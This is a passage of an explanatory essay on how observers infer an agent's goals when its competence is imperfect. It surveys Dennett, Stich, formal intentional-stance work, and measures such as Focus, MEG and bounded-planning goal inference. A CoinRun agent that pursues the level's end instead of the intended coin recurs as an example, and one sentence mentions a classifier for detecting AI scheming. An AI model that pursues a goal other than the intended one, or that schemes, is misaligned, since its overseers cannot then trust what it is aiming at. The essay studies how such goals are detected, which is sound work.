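David Lewis extended the problem to desires. His *Radical Interpretation* (1974) asks how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Some of Lewis's constraints on the answer concern language, but two bear directly on goals and competence. The *rationalization principle* requires that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's version of *charity* requires that Karl believe and want what he ought to, given his evidence and training. In practice, this is roughly what we would have believed and wanted in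 his place.

Rationalization on its own would permit almost any explanation. A man who walks into a lamp post every morning might enjoy it, or might believe that it prevents headaches, and either would give him a reason. Charity counts against both explanations unless something in his life could have led him to such a taste or belief. Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since it doesn't come from watching Karl.

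Lewis was confident that the constraints would leave no serious ambiguity. If someone proved that two substantially different interpretations of Karl fitted them all perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and had no proof of it.

### How the intentional stance assigns a goal

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turns interpretation into a method of prediction, the intentional stance. It has four steps:

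1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

An agent ought to believe roughly all the truths that its experience has made available and that bear on its interests. The basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and from these we derive desires for whatever the agent believes is the best means to them. So the rules for attributing beliefs and desires refer to each other. False beliefs and harmful desires need a separate explanation. For instance, somebody may believe a falsehood because he rightly believes that a clever and honest friend told him so.

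The observer starts with an assumption about competence, that the agent is perfectly rational, before knowing what it wants. The observer then, as Dennett puts it, "revises downward as circumstances dictate". Someone who starts this way would not conclude that the agent at the two doors wants to avoid the coin but mostly walks towards it.

The method is harder to apply to the CoinRun agent, which can be read in two ways. If the agent wants to reach the end of the level, all its beliefs can be true. If it wants the coin, it must falsely believe that the coin is at the far right. The rule about experience favours the first reading, since the coin is visible on the screen. But training also gave the agent strong grounds for the false belief, because the coin was at the far right in every training level. Both readings also predict that the agent will run past the coin.

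If fitting past behaviour were the only test for attributing a goal, the test would be useless, because every object would pass. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The description fits, since the lectern stays put, but he rejects it because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match. With a chess player, by contrast, we learn something new from the intentional stance, which typically narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

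Choosing the goal that best predicts an agent's behavior is better than choosing whichever goal the agent scores best on. An agent playing CoinRun achieves "touch the ground at least once" in every run, but attributing that goal to it hardly helps anyone predict what it will do in the next one. An observer who attributes the goal of reaching the end can predict jumps and detours in levels the agent has never seen, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong.

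Dennett holds that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. One might object that its usefulness depends on the observer. An engineer doesn't need to attribute beliefs and desires to a thermostat to predict it, and sufficiently clever Martians, tracking every particle, wouldn't need to attribute them to us. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors and still fail to see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

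He also explains why richer behaviour should leave fewer plausible interpretations. The mechanism of a simple thermostat could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its inner states need not be "about" temperature. As we give it eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it becomes harder to find another setting in which the same machinery would work. Eventually only one interpretation remains in practice, although others are always possible in principle.

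*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would set a stricter requirement, allowing intentional concepts only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. That would exclude ordinary thermostats but probably admit the CoinRun agent, whose jumps, waits and dodges have little in common except that they get it further to the right. But it wouldn't settle whether the agent wants to reach the end of the level or wants a coin that it believes is there.

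### Mistakes and malfunctions

A method that starts from perfect rationality has trouble with ordinary errors. This is Stich's main objection in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a reprint of an older essay. If beliefs and desires are by definition those of an ideally rational agent, we can't say that an astronaut set his controls wrongly because he miscalculated, or that a man with a chocolate allergy wants a bar that will give him a week of painful hives. People say such things all the time, and psychologists who study reasoning errors need to say them.

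Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work and calls one the *hard line*. When a prediction fails, we first ask whether the person lacked some information or had other priorities, and only then question their rationality. If they remain unpredictable, we switch from the intentional stance to the *design stance*, in which we predict that a thing will do what it was designed to do. Most people predict an alarm clock this way without knowing what is inside it. If the clock has been filled with liquid helium, the design stance fails too, and we can predict what the clock will do only from physics.

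Stich answers with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. The boy may believe that a quarter is worth 23 cents, he may want to cheat, or he may be bad at sums. The hard line requires us to try the first two explanations before the third. Stich would first think that the boy is bad at sums, and surely most people would agree. An observer who follows the hard line will tend to mistake incompetence for a hidden motive. The classifier in *Scheming in the wild* labels unclear cases as ordinary error, so it tends to make the opposite mistake.

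Falling back on the design stance doesn't remove the circle either, because an observer has to know what a design is for before calling anything a malfunction. A clockmaker can say what a clock is for, but a person has no such designer. Dennett sometimes appeals to natural selection instead, but Stich points out that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. For example, an animal that falls ill once may afterwards avoid every food that resembles what it ate. Most of its beliefs about what is poisonous are then false, but the habit may serve it well where other food is plentiful. The animal is bad at judging food but good at staying alive, so an observer has to know which of these its behaviour is for before calling the habit a defect.

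Under the *soft line*, which Stich also finds in Dennett, the observer may attribute specific imperfections, such as a poor memory, and learn from experience which ones best predict a given agent's behavior. Dennett was uneasy about this and compared it to a new rule of chess under which a game with up to *k* illegal moves still counts as legal. But he accepted that people correct their attributions using what they have learned about human weaknesses, and that chess players predict lapses, such as an opponent forgetting about a knight once the queen has moved.

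The soft line is more realistic, and Stich prefers it, but it rules out fewer goals. The assumption of perfect rationality is false, but it narrows the possible goals a great deal, because it implies that an agent that fails to get something easily within its reach can't have wanted it. Each imperfection the observer allows adds another way to explain such a failure. If the list of permitted imperfections is long enough, almost any goal will fit the agent's behavior again, as it did when Armstrong and Mindermann allowed every possible planner. An observer therefore needs independent evidence about which imperfections an agent has.

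Stich himself thinks that we measure other people against ourselves, not against ideal rationality. He illustrates this with two men who work at a factory. Oscar, an engineer, fails to stop a dangerous operation because seeing the danger in his data required a theorem that a mathematician proved only six months later. We excuse him easily. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes, but he fails to do it. He claims he remembered the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to give the order. We don't accept this and start looking for a sinister motive. On Stich's view, we treat the two men differently because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

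That seems right as a description of how people judge one another. It is less promising as a way of judging agents unlike us, since an insect or a computer program may well make mistakes that no human would. An observer who treats every unfamiliar mistake like Otto's will attribute motives the agent doesn't have.

### Two readings of the same person

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that an agent need not have a single best interpretation. If it always did, relying on interpretation could still be harmless. He starts with a picture of black and white stripes partly hidden by random-looking noise. Jones predicts the picture from the stripes alone and accepts a high rate of error. Brown uses a more complicated description that captures some order in the noise, and he is wrong only about 5% of the time. Both can make money by betting on what comes next.

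Brown's pattern isn't necessarily more profitable. If Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, and both bet a dollar at even odds, Jones gains an average of 50 cents per bet and Brown gains 90 cents. But if Brown's calculations are so laborious that he can make only 10 bets a day while Jones makes 20, Brown earns an average of $9 a day and Jones earns $10. Neither man could profit this way by betting on an illusion, so Dennett regards both patterns as real.

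Brown and Jones then predict the behaviour of a woman, Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but idealise her differently, so they sometimes make different bets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both predict the same 100 choices she makes between two options. They are both right 80 times and both wrong 4 times. In the other 16 cases they disagree, and each is right 8 times. Each man has then predicted 88 choices correctly and attributes his 12 failures to noise, but they share only 4 of those failures. If nothing in the pattern of successes and failures would help either man improve his account, Dennett sees no deeper fact that would make one of them right about Ella's real beliefs and the other wrong.

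A third person could do better by listening to both Brown and Jones. When the two agree, they are right 80 times out of 84, or about 95% of the time. But on the 16 occasions when they disagree, the third person has only even odds of being right about what Ella wanted.

The disagreement may be about something as grave as suicide. Dennett imagines that Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Dennett argues, Brown's interpretation isn't necessarily better overall, because Jones may treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett still thinks an interpreter can lose the argument, for example by having to explain that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

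This is a fair point about which interpretation is true, but a count of correct predictions treats all errors as equal. Anyone responsible for Ella's safety would want the interpretation that predicts better where errors matter most, even if it predicted her dinners slightly less well. The same goes for anyone who attributes goals to an agent because it might do serious harm.

In these examples, noise is a failure of the interpreter's predictions. In a footnote, Dennett takes up the separate question of whether the *agent* has made a mistake. He describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but think it is carrying out different computations. Both think it occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett says there is no answer to the question of which machine it really is.

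Suppose a machine takes two digits from 0 to 9 and prints a number. For 55 of the 100 possible inputs, the digits add up to 9 or less and the machine prints the correct sum. For the other 45, it prints the full sum in 20 cases and drops the leading 1 in 25, so 7 and 5 may give 2 instead of 12. One observer says the machine adds but sometimes fails to carry, which makes it right for 75 inputs. Another says its task is to give the last digit of the sum and that it sometimes prints too much, which makes it right for 80. Both observers expect the same output for every input, but they never count the same output as an error. We can't tell from the output alone which of the two tasks, if either, is the machine's own.

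Davidson was less troubled by such cases. As Dennett quotes him, two equally good interpretations are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed because Brown and Jones expect Ella to do different things, whereas switching temperature scales doesn't change what anyone expects to happen. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, took beliefs to be structures in the brain, with noise added on the way to behaviour. If he was right, at least one of Ella's two interpreters is mistaken, and the evidence is in her brain.

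It's hard to know how often a person's behaviour fits two interpretations equally well. Ella is an invented case, and in *True Believers* Dennett himself called radically different interpretations of human beings "practically negligible". Such ties are presumably more common with simpler agents, whose behaviour provides less evidence to an interpreter.

### Every policy has an interpretation

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical version of the idea. They assume that the observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. An interpretation consists of an imaginary environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and a signal that marks success, together called a *teleo-environment*. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. The interpretation is permissible if the system's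 policy is optimal for it, meaning that no other policy would give a higher probability of success. The system's real environment doesn't affect whether an interpretation is permissible.

Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, because the definition allows a trivial one in which nothing the agent does affects its chance of success. Every policy is optimal under that interpretation, just as every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

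Some interpretations are more informative because only one policy is optimal for them. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy can be uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. The agent at the two doors, which goes right 80% of the time, does not meet this condition. If going right succeeds with probability *a* and going left with probability *b*, the agent succeeds with probability 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*. This equals the larger of *a* and *b* only when the two are equal, and then always going left would be just as good. So no interpretation explains why the agent goes right 80% of the time rather than, say, 30%.

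An agent that always goes right does have such an interpretation, in which it believes that a single left turn would make success impossible. We can construct a similar interpretation for any deterministic policy, however strange, so optimal behaviour in this sense can't distinguish agents from other systems. Also, although an interpretation determines a unique policy, more than one interpretation can fit that policy. An agent that always goes right might believe that there is a prize on the right or a trap on the left, and McGregor and colleagues note that the alternatives can differ greatly in character.

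In the basic version of this framework, no agent makes mistakes. Any apparent failure counts as a sensible action in the world the agent supposedly believes in. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin counts as a flawless coin-seeker that believes the coin is always at the far right. The framework therefore describes the intentional stance without its usual checks. It has no counterpart to Dennett's rule that agents mostly believe the truth about their surroundings, which would exclude many of these readings.

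Even the attributed beliefs can mislead. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that either succeeds at its first step and enters situation X, or fails and enters situation Y. It can't tell which situation it is in. To succeed at its second step, it must do A in X or B in Y. It cares only about succeeding at least once, so it should do B even if there is a 90% chance that it is in X, because in X it has already succeeded and its next action doesn't matter. An observer who sees it do B might conclude that it thinks it is in Y, but it may think Y is unlikely and act as though Y were certain.

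The framework can represent limited competence by comparing a policy only with others that are subject to the same limits, for example on memory. In a simple version of the *absent-minded driver* problem, a driver must leave the road at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves at the first and fails, and if he never exits, he also fails. If he exits with probability *p* each time, he succeeds with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at *p* = 1/2. The best this driver can do is therefore to choose at random, which looks aimless. An observer who overestimates his memory would call him incompetent or look for another goal to explain his behaviour.

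McGregor and colleagues say that their framework doesn't rank interpretations or pick out the natural ones, and they suspect that an agent's limits may help to do this. That is plausible, since an agent's real limits would exclude many interpretations. But working out those limits already involves judging the agent's competence.

### Goals without an interpreter

Many biologists think that organisms have goals whether or not anyone finds it useful to mention them. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) surveys three contexts in which biologists discuss goals. Biologists describe processes such as migration and embryonic development as directed at an end. Researchers who study animal behaviour ask whether an animal acts on a mental representation of its goal. Evolutionary biologists explain traits as if the organism were a rational agent, for example by saying that a female rat kills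 malformed offspring because she "knows" they won't survive. For each context, Okasha asks whether the attribution is literally true and, if not, whether it is a bias that science should get rid of or a useful way of thinking.

The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process has a goal if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint, as when a salmon returns to the stream where it was born. The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for signs of a goal in the behaviour itself. He held that a goal-directed system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes, and that it corrects its course after a disturbance, as the human body does in keeping the blood at about 90% water. He added a condition to exclude cases such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

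Nagel's account requires competence, though not an interpreter. A creature that wanted something but gave up at the first obstacle wouldn't count as having that goal, because it wouldn't correct its course. Mayr's account avoids this difficulty, since a program could guide an animal badly. Nagel objected that we can't observe the program, and Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. If Mayr is right, there is a fact about which of a salmon's turns were mistakes, but an observer still has to work it out.

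Okasha doubts that goal-directedness is the objective scientific category that Mayr and Nagel took it to be. Both assumed they already knew which processes have goals, apart from a few hard cases, and tested their definitions against those judgements. Nagel rejected Mayr's account partly because it implies that the knee reflex has a goal, when intuitively it has none.

Biologists can't infer an organism's goal just from what its behaviour evolved to do. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright about freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Wright said their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can check with lamps, while the function of the behaviour is to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. If so, plankton that follow a lamp into the path of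 a fish have made a fatal mistake when judged by the behaviour's function, but no mistake when judged by the goal Wright gave them.

Animals face the same problem when they interpret one another. Rajcic and Søgaard, who think a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, imagine two mice competing for a piece of cheese. One mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese. The other mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best move depends on which is true.

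An interpreter who infers a goal from behaviour has to assume that the agent is rational enough, or enough like the interpreter, for its beliefs and desires to make sense of most of what it does. Both Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella are consistent with that assumption. So are two accounts of the CoinRun agent, one on which it wants to reach the end of the level and one on which it wants the coin and wrongly believes the coin is there.

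## Can a statistical model tell aiming at a goal from reaching it?

A measure that gives AlphaGo credit for trying to win, even while it keeps losing to AlphaZero, can't look only at its results. In *Focus*, Adam Shimi proposes comparing an agent's policy with the policies that training for a goal would produce. To find out how hard an agent is trying to get a coin, an observer would take three steps:

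1. Define a reward of 1 for every state in which the agent has the coin and 0 for every other state.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with this reward, including the poor ones from early in training.
3. Find the policy in this collection that is closest to the agent's own. The smaller the distance, the greater the agent's *focus* on the coin.

The distance can be the share of situations in which two policies choose different actions. If there are 50 situations and the nearest trained policy acts differently in 5 of them, the distance is 10%. The collection includes weak policies as well as strong ones, so a mediocre program that learned Go by being rewarded for winning is at distance zero, however often it loses.

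It is hard to decide how much training is enough. If training may start from any policy and stop immediately, the collection contains every policy, and every agent counts as fully focused on every goal. Shimi suggested that training should have to update the value of every state at least once. Commenters replied that this is too strict if the program updates one state at a time, because a program that had visited every position in Go would be extremely capable. If updating one state also changes the values of others, the condition may be too easy to meet. Shimi dropped the condition and had no replacement. Any minimum amount of training also brings back a minimum level of competence, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

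Broad goals are a further problem, because adding states to a goal never lowers an agent's focus on it. A robot that only fetches bananas is also fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". Shimi would give broad goals less weight, and a commenter suggested testing the robot in a place that has no bananas but does have a chessboard one move from checkmate.

Neighbouring goals are also hard to separate. Another commenter's example amounts to a long corridor in which an agent can step forward or go back to the start. If the corridor has 1,000 squares, and one agent wants to reach square 500 while another wants to reach square 501, their policies differ only on square 500. The distance between them is therefore 0.1%, and each agent is almost fully focused on the other's goal.

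### Goals as explanations

An observer could instead treat a goal as an explanation and ask how well it predicts what the agent does. Morgan Rogers tried this in a series of posts, but admits in *Goal-directedness* that it did not avoid the problem of competence. His example is a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wants sugar" is a reasonable explanation, but "it wants to be in the trap" predicts the wasp's behaviour better. Similarly, if a chess player loses more often than it wins, the best explanation may be that it is trying to lose.

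Rogers proposes adding constraints to the explanation, such as limited reasoning, limited knowledge or false beliefs. Suppose sweet berries are worth +2 to an animal and poisonous ones −100, and one plant in 50 is poisonous. If the animal can't tell the plants apart, the average value of a berry is (49 × 2 − 100) / 50 = −0.04, so it does best to avoid all the berries. An observer who can tell the two kinds apart might think the animal dislikes sweet berries.

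The constraint corrects that mistake, provided the observer has independent reason to believe the constraint applies. But an observer could also keep the claim that the CoinRun agent wants coins by adding a similar constraint, that the agent can't recognise a coin away from the wall. Rogers counts complexity against an explanation, and constraints add complexity, so the observer still has to weigh a simple explanation with the wrong goal against a more complicated one with the right goal.

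### Agents and devices

Before asking which goal a system has, one can ask whether it is worth describing in terms of goals at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* chooses its outputs to pursue a goal. Their method starts with even odds on the two kinds and uses Bayes' rule to shift the odds towards whichever kind made the observed behaviour more probable.

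They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what lay in front of it, while an agent wanted one of the four balloons. To allow for imperfect agents, they assumed an agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the other moves. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1.

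The results mostly match intuition. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. The odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. A statistical model can also recognise a goal in clumsy behaviour. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the fastest route took 36, and the odds that it was an agent were about 98,000 to one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was difficult to reach, which made up for the detours.

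The verdict can depend on what the observer assumes agents can do. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the observer assumed that agents keep one goal throughout, the device explanation was about a trillion times as probable as the agent explanation. If the observer assumed that agents can occasionally change goals, the agent explanation was about 700 trillion times as probable for the same path.

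The treatment of mistakes can also fail to distinguish wanting something from wanting to avoid it. Suppose the agent at the two doors goes right 8 times out of 10. If it wants the coin on the right, it has made 8 good choices and 2 mistakes, with probability (1 − ε)⁸ε². If it wants to avoid the coin, it has made 2 good choices and 8 mistakes, with probability (1 − ε)²ε⁸. Averaged over all values of ε, both probabilities are 1/495, so the method can't tell which goal the agent has. This problem didn't arise in the grid because all four candidate goals were to reach a balloon. An observer could break the tie by assuming that ε is below one half, meaning that the agent usually does what is best for its goal.

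### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a given goal helps to predict an agent's choices. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. They express the goal as a *utility function*, which plays the same part as a reward function, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Decide which variables are the agent's decisions and which outcomes its utility depends on.
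2. For each average utility that some policy could earn, take the most random policy that earns it.
3. Find the policy in this set that best predicts what the agent does.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

The score of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent took. In symbols,

MEG = max E[Σ (log *p*(action) − log(1/*n*))]

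where *p* is the probability under the model policy, *n* is the number of options, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and the maximum is over the policies from step 2. These policies are as random as possible ("maximum entropy") so that they assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. They cover every level of success, because MacDermott and colleagues don't want to assume that only optimal agents have goals.

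For a single decision, the most random policy at each level of success follows the Boltzmann formula with its own β. The agent at the two doors goes right 80% of the time, and the best-fitting β (about 1.39 if the coin is worth 1) predicts exactly that. The average log probability of the agent's choices under this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Predicting 50% for each door gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, MEG, is about 0.19 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.28 bits. An agent that always went right would score 0.69 nats, or one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

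If the agent goes right 80 times in 100, these small numbers add up to about 19.3 nats, meaning its choices are about 230 million times as probable under the model as under random choice. An observer can be practically certain that the coin is related to the agent's behaviour.

But MEG gives the same score whether the agent is pursuing the coin or avoiding it. The model policies include ones with negative β, so the coin-avoider, with β ≈ −1.39, also scores 0.19 nats. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, including a negative one, leaves MEG unchanged. They accept this because they want to know how likely it is that an agent's performance on a goal is an accident, and consistently terrible performance is as unlikely to be an accident as excellent performance.

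They also describe a signed version, which is negative when the agent does worse than a random policy. In this version, the agent scores +0.19 for wanting the coin and −0.19 for wanting to avoid it. The sign is useful if agents generally do better than chance at what they want, but the calculation gives no evidence that they do.

### How much of the score is competence?

When the goal is given, any two agents whose policies earn the same average utility get the same MEG score. This follows from the formulas MacDermott and colleagues use for *Markov decision processes*, problems in which an agent makes a series of choices and always knows the current state. The best-fitting model policy is the one that earns the same average utility as the agent.

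MacDermott and colleagues illustrate MEG with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and then goes left or right. Suppose one mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time on either side. Another always gets it on the left but only 60% of the time on the right, perhaps because it sees badly on that side. Both get the cheese 80% of the time on average, so both have a MEG score of 0.19 nats for the goal of getting it. The score therefore can't distinguish a mouse that is careless on both sides from one with a specific handicap.

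MEG also fails to detect AlphaGo's goal of winning if AlphaGo never beats AlphaZero. AlphaGo and a program that plays random moves would both win no games against AlphaZero, so their average utility for winning would be the same. The best-fitting β would then be 0, and so would AlphaGo's MEG for winning. Against weaker opponents, AlphaGo would win and have a high MEG. MEG can therefore detect a goal that an agent sometimes fails to reach, but not one where trying makes no difference to the result.

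MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a 4-by-10 grid. The agent had to cross from the top left corner to the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top row while a wind sometimes blew it upwards. An optimal policy with a one-square goal scored 37.8. For the grid's own reward, an agent that took a random step 10% of the time scored 2.4, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. The score of 2.4 is very low for an agent that still makes the right move nearly every time, presumably because mistakes next to a cliff lose a lot of reward.

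The researchers also measured MEG without specifying the goal. MEG is then the highest score for any utility function in some class, and they used a neural network to search for it. The agent with 10% random steps scored 26.1 in this search, so its movements were still easy to predict from *some* goal. The search can miss the best utility function, so these scores are lower bounds. That may be why the optimal policy with the one-square goal scored 34.3, slightly less than it did for its real goal.

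In the second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one corner square to up to four squares along each of the two edges that meet there, and computed an optimal policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 with the smallest goal to 16.8 and 18.9 with the two largest, because a larger goal is easier to reach and reaching it is therefore weaker evidence of trying. But the score from the search stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true goal did.

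For the larger goals, the best-scoring goal was wrong. The researchers had computed the policy to reach any of the goal squares, with near and far ones differing only in how hard they were to reach, but the search gave the best score to a goal that included only the near ones. Focus errs in the opposite direction because it never gives a broader goal a lower score. Neither measure reliably predicts what the agent would do if somebody blocked the nearest squares.

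By a related theorem, if an agent's decisions can affect an outcome only through something else, the agent scores at least as high for that means as for the outcome. For instance, if a mouse's movements affect whether it eats only through where it ends up, it scores at least as high for its position as for food. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an observer therefore needn't look arbitrarily far ahead, because an agent with plans for next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow. But a high score doesn't show whether the agent wants a thing for its own sake.

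If the search includes utility functions defined over the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the agent can be described as wanting to do whatever it does. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by leaving actions out of the variables that utility may depend on. Restricting the variables can also hide a real goal, since an agent strongly directed at something nobody thought to include may score close to zero. They therefore describe MEG as a measure of the *evidence* that a set of variables provides.

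### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the definition with three variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as directed towards anything it can't influence. The second is the stone that can't move. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

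MacDermott and colleagues already answer the first two by proving that an agent's MEG is zero for any utility function it can't affect. If there is no cheese, every policy earns the same average utility. The most random policy that earns it chooses at random, so assuming the goal doesn't improve the prediction. A stone can't affect the outcome either, and because it has only one option, its maximum score is log 1 = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the proposition may resolve the stone case. They add that if 0 is the only possible score, it is also the highest, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true, but 0 is also the score MacDermott and colleagues give to random behaviour.

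The black hole case is less clear, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, because the answer depends on how we describe the situation. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, both directions are worth the same and MEG is zero, even for a mouse that always goes left. The proposition applies directly only when the decision has no causal link to the outcome. Here one could draw such a link, since the mouse moves into the hole, but its choice still makes no difference to its utility. If utility also depends on the route or the time taken, the same mouse may have a high MEG.

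The zeros may be correct as statements of evidence, but they don't show that the agent has no goal. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of a maze that has no cheese also scores zero for getting cheese. We would ordinarily say it is looking for food, perhaps because we have seen mice search in places where there was food.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just one ingredient, and it may want to eat it now or save it for later. In general, one goal may include all the conditions of another plus one more. If the extra condition held in every run, both goals give every run the same utility and MEG can't tell them apart. More runs will help only if they include cases where the shared conditions hold without the extra one, and somebody has to think of the extra condition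 to look for those cases.

### Planning on a limited budget

A measure based only on the utility an agent earns leaves out much of what the agent did before it failed. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) use that information in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their observer assumes that an agent is trying to reach its goal but can't think through everything in advance. The agent examines possible future situations until it runs out of its *search budget*, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The budget varies at random, averaging 38 situations in their main tests.

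To infer a goal, the observer simulates agents of this kind with different goals and budgets. It gives more weight to the simulated agents whose movements match the real agent's, drops those that fit badly, and extends the remaining plans as the real agent moves. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the simulated agents that have it.

One of their tests used a maze with locked doors and keys that each work only once. The agent wanted a red, yellow or blue gem. In one run, it picked up a key and walked past the door to the red gem. It ignored two more keys at the bottom of the maze and used its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It needed the two keys it had ignored to get through, so it could never reach the blue gem.

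An agent that planned perfectly would not have done this to get the blue gem. An agent with a small planning budget might, because its search could stop at a plan that gets it closer to the gem, before reaching the point where it runs out of keys. The mistake is evidence that the agent wants the blue gem, because an agent with that goal is more likely to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an agent would waste the key this way 30% of the time if it wanted the blue gem and 2% of the time if it wanted either of the others. An observer who started with equal probabilities for the three gems would then give blue a probability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02 + 0.02), or about 88%.

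Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem. A program that assumed Boltzmann-rational actions inferred that it wanted the red one. Another method, which assumed that the agent could always still reach its goal from its current position, went back to equal probabilities for all three gems once none of them was reachable.

The approach also suits AlphaGo better than MEG does. A program that doesn't search far enough for winning moves will lose to a stronger one, but its moves will still look like the product of a search for winning moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't test this on Go.

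Over larger sets of runs, some optimal and some not, they recorded how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the run:

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planning | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, with runs seen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

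The Boltzmann program did no better than guessing on the gems and the servers, but its calculation was too large to finish properly, so those results are weak evidence about whether Boltzmann rationality explains mistakes well. The researchers also tested it with the runs supplied in advance, which is impossible in practice but made the calculation manageable. It then identified the true goal more often than the limited-planning program in all four tasks. The clearest advantages of modelling the budget are therefore speed and the ability to interpret runs like the one with the wasted key.

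The limited-planning program also agreed well with people. Eight volunteers judged the agent's goal at several points in ten runs, six of which involved poor or failed plans. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the limited-planning program's and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann program with advance knowledge. This small pilot study shows that people interpret failure much as the limited-planning program does, but that interpretation may be wrong for agents unlike people.

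### When the assumed limitation is wrong

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested what happens when the observer is wrong about how the agent plans. With the right assumptions, the program identified the correct gem in 73% of cases. Accuracy fell to 53% when the agents examined an average of 8 situations instead of the assumed 38, and to 58% when they used Boltzmann-rational actions. In the blocks task, it fell from 87% to 43% when the agents had a much cruder sense of how close they were to their goal. Part of the drop comes from the agents' own randomness, which makes any inference harder.

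Some wrong assumptions did no harm. When agents judged distances in the maze better than the observer assumed, the observer's accuracy rose to 90%. For five human players, it was 79% with the gems and 73% with the blocks. So the observer doesn't need an exact model of the agent's limitations, at least when the agent is reasonably competent and the list of possible goals is short and contains the true one.

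Later work relaxes the requirement for a short list of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the observer proposes goals as it watches. If an agent puts the letter *i* on top of *n*, for example, the observer may add "pink" to the words the agent might be spelling. The model still assumes that the agent chooses its actions by the Boltzmann formula and so favours efficient routes to its goal.

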